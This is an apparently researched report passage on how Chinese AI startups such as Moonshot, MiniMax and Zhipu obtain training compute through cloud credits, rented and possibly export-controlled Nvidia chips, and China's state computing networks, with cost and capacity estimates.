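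These totals count chips, which differ in computing power. The hardware settings in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* imply 0.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for a 910C, 0.99 for an H100 and 2.25 for each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system. Huawei's own figure for the 910C is about a quarter higher. At the lower figure, 1.6 million 910Cs would equal about 970,000 H100s or 430,000 of the Blackwells. But Huawei's output includes other models, and many of the chips in the total suit inference better than training.

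Sources also differ in what they count as one chip. The 910C consists of two pieces of silicon in one package with 128 gigabytes of memory. The 64-gigabyte processors in *SLAI T-Rex* are evidently individual halves of a 910C, so the same cluster could appear as 1,000 chips in one source and 2,000 in another.

The shortage does not necessarily prevent an individual frontier training run, since a cluster of 50,000 chips, the size Meituan reported, is about 3 per cent of Huawei's estimated supply for the year. But the shortage does limit how many companies can build such clusters while also running experiments and serving users. Start-ups compete for the same chips with Huawei's largest customers, including DeepSeek, which has reportedly ordered 160,000 for Inner Mongolia.

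## Where do startups without clusters get their compute?

Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun are the Chinese developers that most clearly rent their compute. None of them belongs to a group with a cloud business, and none inherited a cluster as DeepSeek did. Buying a cluster of 20,000 H200s would cost about $740 million, at the price of roughly $37,000 per chip implied by the server prices that CNA reported. By comparison, Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $27 million.

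Startups founded in 2023, such as Moonshot and StepFun, also had only a few months to order H800s before Nvidia lost the right to sell them to China that year. The big cloud groups had already bought tens of thousands.

| Startup | Known or reported provider | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Alibaba, a small Beijing firm (disputed), and clouds abroad | Unnamed people, financing documents, US officials |
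| MiniMax | Alibaba Cloud and other clouds | Its own listing documents |
| Zhipu | None identified | Its listing accounts show heavy spending on computing |
| StepFun | None identified | Public information covers its investors only |

### Shares for computing time

A cloud company that invests in a startup can pay part of the price in cloud credits, a prepaid balance that the startup can spend only on that company's machines. The startup issues shares for the full price, including the credits. The cloud company normally records the credits as revenue as the startup uses them to train and run its models. The cloud company can also invest cash that the startup agrees to spend on the company's cloud.

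Alibaba's investment in Moonshot is the best-known Chinese example. Alibaba invested a total of about $0.8 billion in preferred stock for about 36 per cent of the company, according to Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). Holders of preferred stock usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. The price implies that Moonshot was worth about $2.2 billion. By May 2024 Tencent was discussing an investment at a $3 billion valuation, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba emerges as major backer of high-flying Chinese start-up Moonshot AI* (2024).

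Alibaba reportedly paid part of the $0.8 billion in credits. Its own description of the investment gives no split between credits and cash, so the proportion is unconfirmed. To see how such a deal works, suppose that half was credits and that supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Alibaba 70 cents:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash that Alibaba pays | 400 |
| Credits that Alibaba grants | 400 |
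| Cost of supplying those credits | 280 |
| Total cost to Alibaba of its 36 per cent | 680 |
| Cloud revenue that Alibaba later records | 400 |

In this example, shares priced at $800 million cost Alibaba $680 million, and Alibaba records $400 million in cloud sales to a customer that never pays it any cash. Moonshot isn't a subsidiary, so Alibaba would normally count these sales as outside revenue, unlike what its own laboratories pay for training Qwen. An investor gauging demand for Alibaba's cloud therefore needs to know how much of that demand Alibaba has financed.

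The credits cost Alibaba less than their $400 million face value only if it has machines to spare. If its cloud is full, Moonshot uses hours that other customers would have paid for, and the credits cost Alibaba the full amount. Alibaba now says it is short of capacity, so this kind of deal would cost it more than in early 2024.

For Moonshot, $400 million in credits would buy 200 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its V3 run. That is enough to run 20,000 chips continuously for nearly 14 months. But a credit is worth less to a startup than a dollar in cash, because it can't pay salaries or rent machines from a cheaper cloud. If Moonshot valued each dollar of credit at 75 cents, it effectively sold its shares for $700 million, and the company's implied value falls from $2.2 billion to $1.9 billion.

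### The chips behind Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model it released in July 2025, on a cluster of H800s with eight chips and two terabytes of main memory in each server, according to InfoQ (2025). Moonshot didn't say who owned the cluster or where it was. The company had little time to buy H800s itself, so it most likely rented them from a Chinese company that had ordered earlier, though it could also have bought them second-hand.

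Moonshot's K2 has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 required. At the speed DeepSeek reached, Moonshot would have needed 2.4 million chip-hours, or roughly $5 million at $2 an hour. Like DeepSeek's figure for V3, this estimate leaves out experiments and failed attempts. A startup with a few hundred million dollars can easily rent enough capacity for one such run.

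Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. At the end of that month Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's account of the report says that Moonshot trained K3 on these chips. According to Asianet Newsable's account, *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, Moonshot uses them to train and power its Kimi models, including K3, which could mean that many of the chips serve users.

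Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. An Alibaba spokesperson called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless" but didn't deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips, and Alibaba wouldn't say which type they were. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment. The claim that there was a large agreement is fairly well supported, since Alibaba could easily have denied it but denied only supplying H200s.

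The chip type is much less certain. Very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by July 2026, according to BIS, so if Alibaba had 20,000 of them for Moonshot by then, they were probably outside the mainland or had entered it without a licence. The sources may also have been wrong about the type, and the chips may have been older Hoppers such as H800s, which Alibaba could have bought lawfully in 2023. Moonshot did use an H200 in a benchmark for the K3 launch, but according to Tom's Hardware, it didn't say where the hardware was.

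The location matters because Alibaba may itself be renting the chips. According to The Next Web, Chinese cloud companies have sometimes leased restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and rented them to customers in China. If Alibaba did this, the foreign owner could check Alibaba's identity without learning that Moonshot was training a model on its chips.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* analyzes K3's published weights and reports that the model's initial values match GB200 or GB300 chips, whereas K2's match Hopper. If the analysis is right, Moonshot didn't start K3 on the H200s that Bloomberg's sources described. A developer can create a model's initial values on one machine and train it on another, but it would be odd to go to the trouble of getting Blackwells and use them only for the first step.

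The number of chips doesn't help to choose between the two accounts. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3's final training run needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. If a Blackwell does a little over twice the work of a Hopper, 20,000 Hoppers could have finished the same run in about three weeks. Perhaps Moonshot pre-trained K3 on Blackwells elsewhere and used Alibaba's chips for experiments, post-training and inference. That would fit both the weights and the wording in Asianet Newsable, but "Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's chips" would then be wrong about pre-training, the most expensive part.

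Moonshot has looked for Nvidia Blackwell chips outside China. The White House says the company accessed some remotely through Thailand. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* cites a CNBC report that it held talks with European cloud providers. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million lease in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

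### A drone distributor's servers

Moonshot may also have rented Blackwells inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a November Bloomberg report about financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent the servers for 432 million yuan (about $65 million), several times the going rate in the United States.

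Their owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a DJI drone distributor. To pay for the hardware it took out a loan of 200 million yuan from a local bank, pledging both the machines and the Moonshot contract as collateral. Its supplier was a business that deals chiefly in alcohol. The documents don't show where that supplier got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence.

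Moonshot disputes the documents. It told Bloomberg that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Its denial could be true, because claiming a contract with a famous tenant would help a small borrower get a loan. But it would be careless of the bank to lend 200 million yuan against a contract without checking with the tenant. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, which could mean that someone corrected a false entry or hid a true one.

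Even if the deal is real, it can't account for the compute used to pre-train K3. Moonshot had already released the model by the signing date in the documents. The deal is also too small. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 of them would have 256. At that scale, pre-training K3 on Blackwells would have taken about two years, based on Unemployment Labs' estimate of the run's size. The chips would be more useful for post-training, experiments or inference.

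If Lingmeixin had to verify its customers, it would know exactly who its tenant was, because the tenant's name helped it get the loan. But it is a drone distributor, not a cloud company in the ordinary sense, so a government listing cloud providers to regulate would be unlikely to include it.

### When the provider is also a shareholder and a rival

A startup that takes cloud credits has less choice about where it trains. If it moves to another cloud, it forfeits the unused credits or has to save them for later. Its engineers will also have fitted their software to one provider's network and storage, as DeepSeek's did with the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, and would need to redo some of that work. Asianet Newsable reports that Alibaba routinely expects its portfolio companies to use its cloud, so they may face some pressure to stay even after spending their credits.

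Around the time of K3's launch, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions so that it could serve its existing users, according to UA.News. A startup this short of capacity depends more on its main supplier, which gives the supplier more bargaining power.

Moonshot has protected itself to some extent by taking money from several large companies. Its backers include Tencent, Meituan and China Mobile, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026). Tencent and China Mobile run clouds, so Moonshot can ask them for chips too. New investment also usually dilutes earlier shareholders, so Alibaba's stake may now be well below the 36 per cent it reported in 2024.

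Alibaba is in a good position to know what Moonshot is doing. It has little doubt about who the customer is, and a shareholder with a stake that large will normally see financial information that an ordinary supplier doesn't. Its cloud engineers can also see how many chips a job has reserved, how long it runs and how much data the chips exchange, so they could tell a pre-training run from ordinary inference without reading Moonshot's data. The formula for the share of training that customer checks can reach includes a factor for the provider's knowledge, *v*, which would be close to one for this arrangement. The factor *w* would be zero, since Alibaba doesn't answer to a Western government.

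A provider with its own models has a reason to misuse this knowledge. It could infer from the timing and size of a reservation that a rival is about to train its next flagship model, and it could give its own laboratory first access to new chips. There is no public evidence that Alibaba has done either to Moonshot. Bloomberg's sources instead say that the two teams had access to comparable resources, and that some Alibaba employees were therefore disappointed when Kimi scored higher than Qwen on several benchmarks.

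Alibaba also has reasons to tolerate a successful rival in its data centres. Suppose a customer moves a $1 million contract from Qwen to Kimi, and Moonshot spends half of the money on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba still receives $500,000 in revenue, and it owns a share of any profit Moonshot makes. It can also sell Kimi directly. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend platform both supported K3 from the day Moonshot published the weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). The conflict of interest is greater when chips are scarce, because two laboratories can't use the same 20,000 chips at once.

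Moonshot's accounts could settle some of these questions. The company has filed to go public in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, but the filing is confidential, so investors can't read the accounts yet.

### MiniMax's spending on clouds

MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish audited accounts. These accounts are better evidence than anything available for Moonshot, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks serious legal trouble.

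MiniMax rents much of the capacity it trains on. Its operating expenses rose from $14.4 million in 2022 to $290.4 million in 2024, and it told investors that the main reason was increased spending on other companies' cloud services for training. It names Alibaba as one of these suppliers because Hong Kong's rules require a company to disclose continuing business with its large shareholders. Alibaba held 13.66 per cent of MiniMax in December 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. This rule would not require MiniMax to disclose a cloud supplier that owned no shares in it, even if that supplier provided just as much computing.

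| Period | Research and development, $ million | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud, $ million | Purchases as a share of research cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.6 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 70.0 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 2024 | 189.0 | 10.0 | 5% |
| January to September 2025 | 180.3 | 58.3 | 32% |

The last column only compares the two amounts. MiniMax also uses Alibaba's machines to serve its users, and it probably counts some of that expense as a cost of sales instead of research. So Alibaba's cloud accounted for at most about a third of MiniMax's research spending in 2025.

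Until 2025 most of MiniMax's computing power must have come from suppliers other than Alibaba. Between 2023 and 2024 its operating expenses grew by $190 million, mainly because of cloud services for training, while its purchases from Alibaba grew by only $7 million. How much each of the other suppliers provided is unclear, though some of the capacity is abroad.

MiniMax then shifted much of its business to Alibaba. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent at least $48 million more there than in the same months of 2024, while its total research budget grew by about $42 million. Some of the extra money may have paid for inference, but MiniMax says it compared several clouds and gave Alibaba a larger share of its orders because of price, technical compatibility and reliability.

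At $2 per chip-hour, $58.3 million would keep about 4,400 chips running for nine months. That is roughly twice as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, though MiniMax also bought other cloud services with the money and may have paid a different rate.

MiniMax expects to spend more, and has capped its purchases from Alibaba at $115 million for 2026, $125 million for 2027 and $135 million for 2028. It hasn't promised to spend that much, and would need new approval to exceed those caps. At the rate of the June 2026 quarter, Alibaba Cloud's AI products bring in about $7 billion a year from outside customers, so even the full $115 million would be less than 2 per cent of those sales.

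The final training run for one model would use only a small part of that sum. Unemployment Labs estimates that MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, needed 500 to 600 Blackwell chips for two to three months. That is about a million chip-hours, which would cost about $5 million even at $5 per chip-hour. M3's weights don't show whether those chips came through Alibaba or another provider.

MiniMax says that it pays Alibaba's standard rates, which are comparable to those of other clouds. According to its accounts, then, it is an ordinary paying customer rather than a startup using up credits. Money still flows in a circle to some extent, because Alibaba bought shares in MiniMax and was a cornerstone investor in its listing, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9*. A cornerstone investor commits to buying shares before the public sale opens. But Alibaba bought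 only $233,009 of access to MiniMax's models in the first nine months of 2025, about 1/250 of what MiniMax paid for Alibaba's cloud.

Alibaba has limited formal power over MiniMax. Its 13.66 per cent stake carries only 3.64 per cent of the votes, and its one representative on the board is a non-executive director. Supplying a growing share of MiniMax's computing may give Alibaba more influence than its votes do, but MiniMax has shown that it can move large amounts of work between clouds within a year.

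### Zhipu and StepFun

Zhipu, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan. The Business Times' *China’s cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets* links the loss to rising spending on computing and on a research team of 657 people. Caixin Global (2025) identifies computing power as the main expense.

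A rough check supports this. If each researcher cost Zhipu a generous 1 million yuan for the half-year, the whole team would account for 657 million yuan, just over a quarter of the loss. Computing probably accounts for much of the rest. But the loss is a poor measure of computing costs, because young companies often have to record a paper loss when their preferred shares become more valuable. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 but spent only $180 million on research.

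Zhipu raised about HK$5 billion in its share sale and planned to spend about 70 per cent of it on model research from 2026 to 2028, according to Caixin Global. That is roughly $150 million a year, enough to rent about 8,600 chips year-round at $2 an hour each if Zhipu spent it on nothing else. Zhipu could afford a respectable training run, but it would have little left for a large cluster of its own.

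It is unclear whose machines Zhipu uses. Zhipu is on a US blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American export rules, which gives it a strong reason to rent from a Chinese company that already has chips. Unemployment Labs reports that the newest of Zhipu's GLM models it could examine match Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. This suggests that Zhipu still had access to Nvidia hardware for its main language models while it trained its image generator on Huawei's Ascend chips.

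Even less is known about StepFun. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded the company in Shanghai in April 2023. Its investors include Tencent and funds belonging to Shanghai's city and district governments, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). StepFun's newest readable models also match Hopper chips.

Tencent could have supplied those chips from its cloud, on terms like Alibaba's with Moonshot, or the Shanghai funds could have helped StepFun get time in a publicly financed data centre. Both are guesses based on who owns StepFun. The company also plans to list in Hong Kong, and its prospectus may at least show how much it spends on computing.

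## What do state computing networks contribute to frontier training?

There is little sign that Chinese developers have trained frontier models on publicly funded machines. The government is building a network to connect the country's data centres and sell time on them, which could help start-ups without their own clusters. By the official count, China had 2,592 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If all of those chips could work together at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they would repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 70 minutes.

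### Four overlapping programmes

"East Data, West Computing" is a plan for where to build data centres. By February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had chosen eight regions as computing hubs. Sixth Tone lists Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, plus the regions around Beijing, the Yangtze delta, the Pearl River delta and Chengdu–Chongqing. The NDRC acted because the east was running short of land and energy, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*.

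DatacenterDynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters* explains that private and state-owned companies build the data centres in these hubs with state backing. State television expected them to invest more than 400 billion yuan a year. TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* later reported a total of only $6.1 billion, less than Alibaba's capital spending in the June quarter of 2026. That total probably excludes much of what companies spent.

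The national integrated computing network would connect these hubs and other data centres, so that customers anywhere could rent capacity in any of them. The NDRC and the National Data Administration, an agency it supervises, are in charge of the network's monitoring and scheduling platform, but the data centres keep their own owners. 黃 (2026) reports in *《駐京專電》發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍* that by the end of 2025 builders had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and a signal took less than 20 milliseconds to travel between them.

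In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman cited an outside estimate that the network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, and said that companies do most of the investing in computing (每日经济新闻, *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, 2026). Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cites unnamed people describing an early draft in which government bonds and state funds would pay for most of a $295 billion programme. Both accounts could be right, because $295 billion is about half of 4 trillion yuan.

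Cities and provinces separately finance "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for data centres full of AI chips. A local government-owned company typically owns the machines and either runs them itself or hires a technology firm to run them. Reuters reviewed tenders and found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021 (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Some of that money went to private companies' projects.

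China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three big state telephone companies, have their own clusters. The central government controls all three, but they pay for much of their equipment out of revenue and borrowing. China Mobile, for example, is building a 1-billion-yuan centre for more than 1,000 servers in the eastern city of Taizhou, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026).

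| Programme | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Data, West Computing | Mostly companies, with state support | The companies that build in the hubs | The same companies |
| National integrated computing network | The state and companies | Each data centre's existing owner | Each centre's operator; government agencies oversee the shared platform |
| Local intelligent computing centres | Cities and provinces, often with partners | Usually a local state-owned company | That company or a contractor |
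| Telecom operators' clusters | The operators | The operators | The operators |

A single building can belong to several of these programmes. China Mobile's centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is both a telecom operator's cluster and part of one of the eight hubs. According to etnet's *《駐京專電》丁薛祥調研算力網建設* (2026), a vice-premier visited it in May 2026 on a tour of the national network, and also visited a base in Hohhot that serves Hefei, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

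### What does the national total measure?

Chinese agencies publish the total in petaFLOPS or exaFLOPS (1,000 petaFLOPS is one exaFLOPS). The industry ministry's figures for June 2025 and June 2026 appear in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* and Lin and Zhang's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The National Data Administration's count for the end of 2025 is in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the NDRC's for March 2026 is in 黃's report. United Daily News' *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) has the latest figure, given by a ministry official.

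| End of | AI capacity, exaFLOPS | Growth over three months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| September 2025 | about 1,050 (calculated from later growth) | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% |

Companies probably did not install chips this unevenly. Part of the jump in late 2025 may reflect better counting or differences in how agencies define computing power. The industry ministry's monitoring platform covered 10 provinces in August 2025 and all 31 a year later, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur make their own estimate, with a growth rate that implies about 1,370 exaFLOPS for 2025, some 14 per cent below the official figure, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected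 to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026).

The national total includes chips owned by private companies such as Alibaba, so it greatly overstates the state's own computing power. It also depends on the number format used to measure speed. An H800's peak speed is about 1 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2 quadrillion with 8-bit ones, so a data centre that reports its 8-bit speed looks twice as powerful. Officials usually announce the total without naming a format, though 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) specifies 16-bit arithmetic for the capacity on the national monitoring platform.

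Even a consistent total would be a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. Suppose one city has 10,000 H800s in a single building, and a province has another 10,000 spread evenly over 100 small centres. Each adds about 10 exaFLOPS to the total. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached, training V3 would take 11 days in the city's building and three years in any one of the small centres.

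The number of large sites is more informative. China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each by September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Any of them could probably train a model of V3's size in a reasonable time if its chips were fast and well connected. The count includes private sites as well as state ones.

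The largest public candidate is in Zhengzhou, in central China, where the supercomputer maker Sugon completed a system on 10 July 2026. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* describes it as a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Three weeks later, the NDRC spokesman still said that 60,000 were running at the site (刘, 2026, *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*), so Sugon may have brought the rest into use gradually. If each of the 100,000 chips performed 60 trillion useful operations a second, about what Meituan's figures for LongCat-2.0 imply for its chips, the cluster could pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in under three weeks.

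A developer would first need exclusive use of the whole machine. An engineer who worked on the system said it was supporting more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials and drug discovery, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. Public supercomputers usually divide their time among many users, which suits scientists better than a company that wants to use every chip for a month.

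### How a scheduling platform places a job

The Zhengzhou site is part of the National Supercomputing Internet, a platform that connects more than 30 computing centres with about 200,000 AI chips. According to CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (2026), a customer describes a job in ordinary language, and the platform splits it into tasks and finds suitable machines. A platform of this kind generally works as follows:

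1. Each data centre registers its chips and regularly reports how many are free and what they cost.
2. A customer specifies the number and type of chips, the software, the amount of data and the deadline.
3. The platform rules out centres that can't do the job and ranks the others by price, waiting time and distance.
4. It copies the program and data to the chosen centre, whose own software puts the job in a queue and assigns chips to it.
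5. When the job ends, the platform returns the results and bills the customer.

A company in Shanghai can sensibly train a model in Inner Mongolia. Copying the data there is relatively easy, since fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 13 hours. The training job then runs for weeks inside one building, so a 20-millisecond delay between the two places makes no difference to it.

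The platform can distribute small, independent jobs across many centres, but pre-training needs a single centre with enough identical chips free at the same time. The platform can't meet that need by combining spare chips from several centres.

So far, officials have mostly built systems to monitor computing power rather than schedule it. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration's platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 exaFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total. By August 2026, it was monitoring 1,450 exaFLOPS, and more than 20 scheduling organisations had joined. The industry ministry has a separate marketplace with over 200 providers, but in September 2026 it still listed nationwide scheduling among its next steps. Another platform, the national computing internet service platform, had gathered 362 exaFLOPS by then, though "gathered" may only mean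 that the centres had listed their machines.

### Can scattered centres train one model together?

DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is to split a training run between distant sites. DeepSeek trained it in steps of about 63 million tokens, each of which took around 20 seconds on 2,048 chips. If half of those chips were in Beijing and half in Guizhou, each site would have to send the other its corrections for all 671 billion parameters after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.3 terabytes. Hubei province advertises intercity routes that run at 400 gigabits a second, and at that speed the transfer would take 27 seconds, longer than the step itself.

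Engineers can send some corrections while the chips are still calculating others. But the transfer takes longer than the calculation, so a step would last at least 27 seconds, and up to 47 without any overlap. For comparison, a single chip's network card in DeepSeek's cluster provided 400 gigabits a second.

Delay between sites would also slow training. In 58 of V3's layers, chips send tokens to experts elsewhere in the cluster and collect the results, both when calculating the output and when calculating the corrections, for a total of 232 transfers. If the experts were split between two cities with a 20-millisecond delay between them, these transfers would add nearly five seconds of waiting for each small batch of text, and one training step contains many such batches. Developers would therefore keep a complete copy of the model at each site, or put whole blocks of layers at one site so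 that data crosses between cities less often.

With enough fibre, two large sites could train a model together. Ten of the 400-gigabit lines would cut the transfer to under three seconds, and most of it could happen during the calculation. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, cited tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training in one place, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. The short transfer time makes his claim plausible, but his laboratory develops such networks, and the result depends heavily on the size of the model. A 10-billion-parameter model has only 20 gigabytes of corrections to send, which takes less than half a second on one 400-gigabit line.

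Thirty small centres are much harder to combine than two big ones. They may have chips from Huawei, Sugon and Nvidia, each of which needs different software, and the other centres have to wait for the slowest. Their operators would all have to keep machines free for the same weeks. Some developers reduce the traffic between sites by training separately at each one for hundreds of steps before combining the results, but the best-known models trained this way are far smaller than V3.

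A scattered network would be more useful for reinforcement learning, which tolerates slower links, and still more useful for inference, which Chinese planners expect to dominate. A China Telecom researcher forecast that inference would make up 80 per cent of the country's computing market by 2029, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

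### Large models trained on public machines

Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, has the clearest record of contributing to frontier training. Its Cloud Brain II cluster has 4,096 of Huawei's early Ascend 910 chips, with a combined peak speed of about one exaFLOPS. The details below come from the developers' own announcements and papers.

| Model | Date | Developer | Machines | Size |
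|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei and Pengcheng Laboratory | 2,048 Ascend 910s | 200 billion parameters |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | At least partly a Chinese Sunway supercomputer | 1.75 trillion parameters, mixture of experts |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory | Ascend 910s at Pengcheng and Nvidia V100s at Baidu | 260 billion parameters |
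| Pengcheng Mind | 2023 | Pengcheng Laboratory | Ascend 910s in Cloud Brain II | 200 billion parameters |
| TeleChat2-115B | September 2024 | China Telecom | Ascends in a cluster of about 10,000 chips | 115 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

The 2021 models were at the frontier in size. The largest version of PanGu-α had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but its developers trained it on far less text. ERNIE 3.0 Titan is the most likely of the 2021 models to have been among the strongest Chinese-language models of its time. It was also a private company's flagship model, trained using public computing capacity.

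None of the later models in the table was at the international frontier in capability. China Telecom's training run for TeleChat2 used twice as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's, but Meta had released Llama 3.1 two months earlier after a run more than five times as large as TeleChat2's. China Telecom also used its own machines, so the run doesn't show how easily an outside developer could rent them.

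The table omits Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state institute, because its link to public machines is weaker. In 2023 it developed InternLM, a 104-billion-parameter model, with SenseTime, a private company that has its own large data centre in Shanghai. For Intern-S1, released in July 2025, the laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, many of them from scientific texts. By the usual rule, that took about 8 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of what Alibaba had already used to pre-train Qwen3. Intern-S1 did well on scientific tests when it came out, but Alibaba had done most of the computing behind it.

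Developers don't always name their suppliers, so the record may be incomplete. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the most important possible exception, since nobody has disclosed who owns the 50,000 Chinese chips used to train it. If they belong to a telecom operator or a local government, state computing capacity has already been used to train a near-frontier model.

The operators' newer clusters are still small by this standard. A China Telecom manager said that a new 10,000-chip cluster in the Pearl River delta would cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, according to HK01. Meituan's run took about five weeks at its steady speed. Few private developers would accept six months for a flagship model when their competitors release new ones several times a year.

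### Vouchers, cheap power and Chinese chips

Local governments also help developers who rent or build their own capacity. With a computing voucher, a company signs an ordinary rental contract and the city pays part of the bill. In late 2024, Shenzhen announced vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year, capped at 10 million yuan per company. The cap is about $1.5 million, roughly a quarter of the rental price of DeepSeek-V3's final run. A voucher of that size could matter a great deal to a small start-up doing fine-tuning, but very little to a frontier developer. United Daily News reports that the main claimants in Hubei come from fields such as chip design, health care and animation.

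Cheap electricity is worth more to companies that serve many users than to those training a single model. A China Mobile manager says in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* that data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and the Yangtze delta. If an H800, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, training V3 in Inner Mongolia instead of the east would save about $255,000, less than 5 per cent of the run's rental price. A one-gigawatt campus like the one DeepSeek plans at Ulanqab would save more than $550 million a year if it ran at full power.

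Some provinces also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips, and that those using foreign chips did not qualify. ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly complained that Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work. The subsidy offsets that extra cost but doesn't make the chips easier to train on.

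The same month, two unnamed people told Reuters that regulators had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources didn't know whether the order applied nationwide. The order could also affect private developers, since most Chinese data centres have received some state money. One private technology company in the north-west had already suspended plans for a data centre that would have used Nvidia chips.

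A developer that wants Nvidia chips on the mainland therefore has a reason to refuse state money, but refusing it may not be enough to get them. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reports that in January 2026 officials told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, even for their own data centres. One source said the government was discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. Asia Times reports that Beijing's preference for Chinese chips has pushed many companies to look for Nvidia capacity in Singapore and Malaysia. The policy has probably increased the amount of frontier training Chinese developers do abroad, at least for now.

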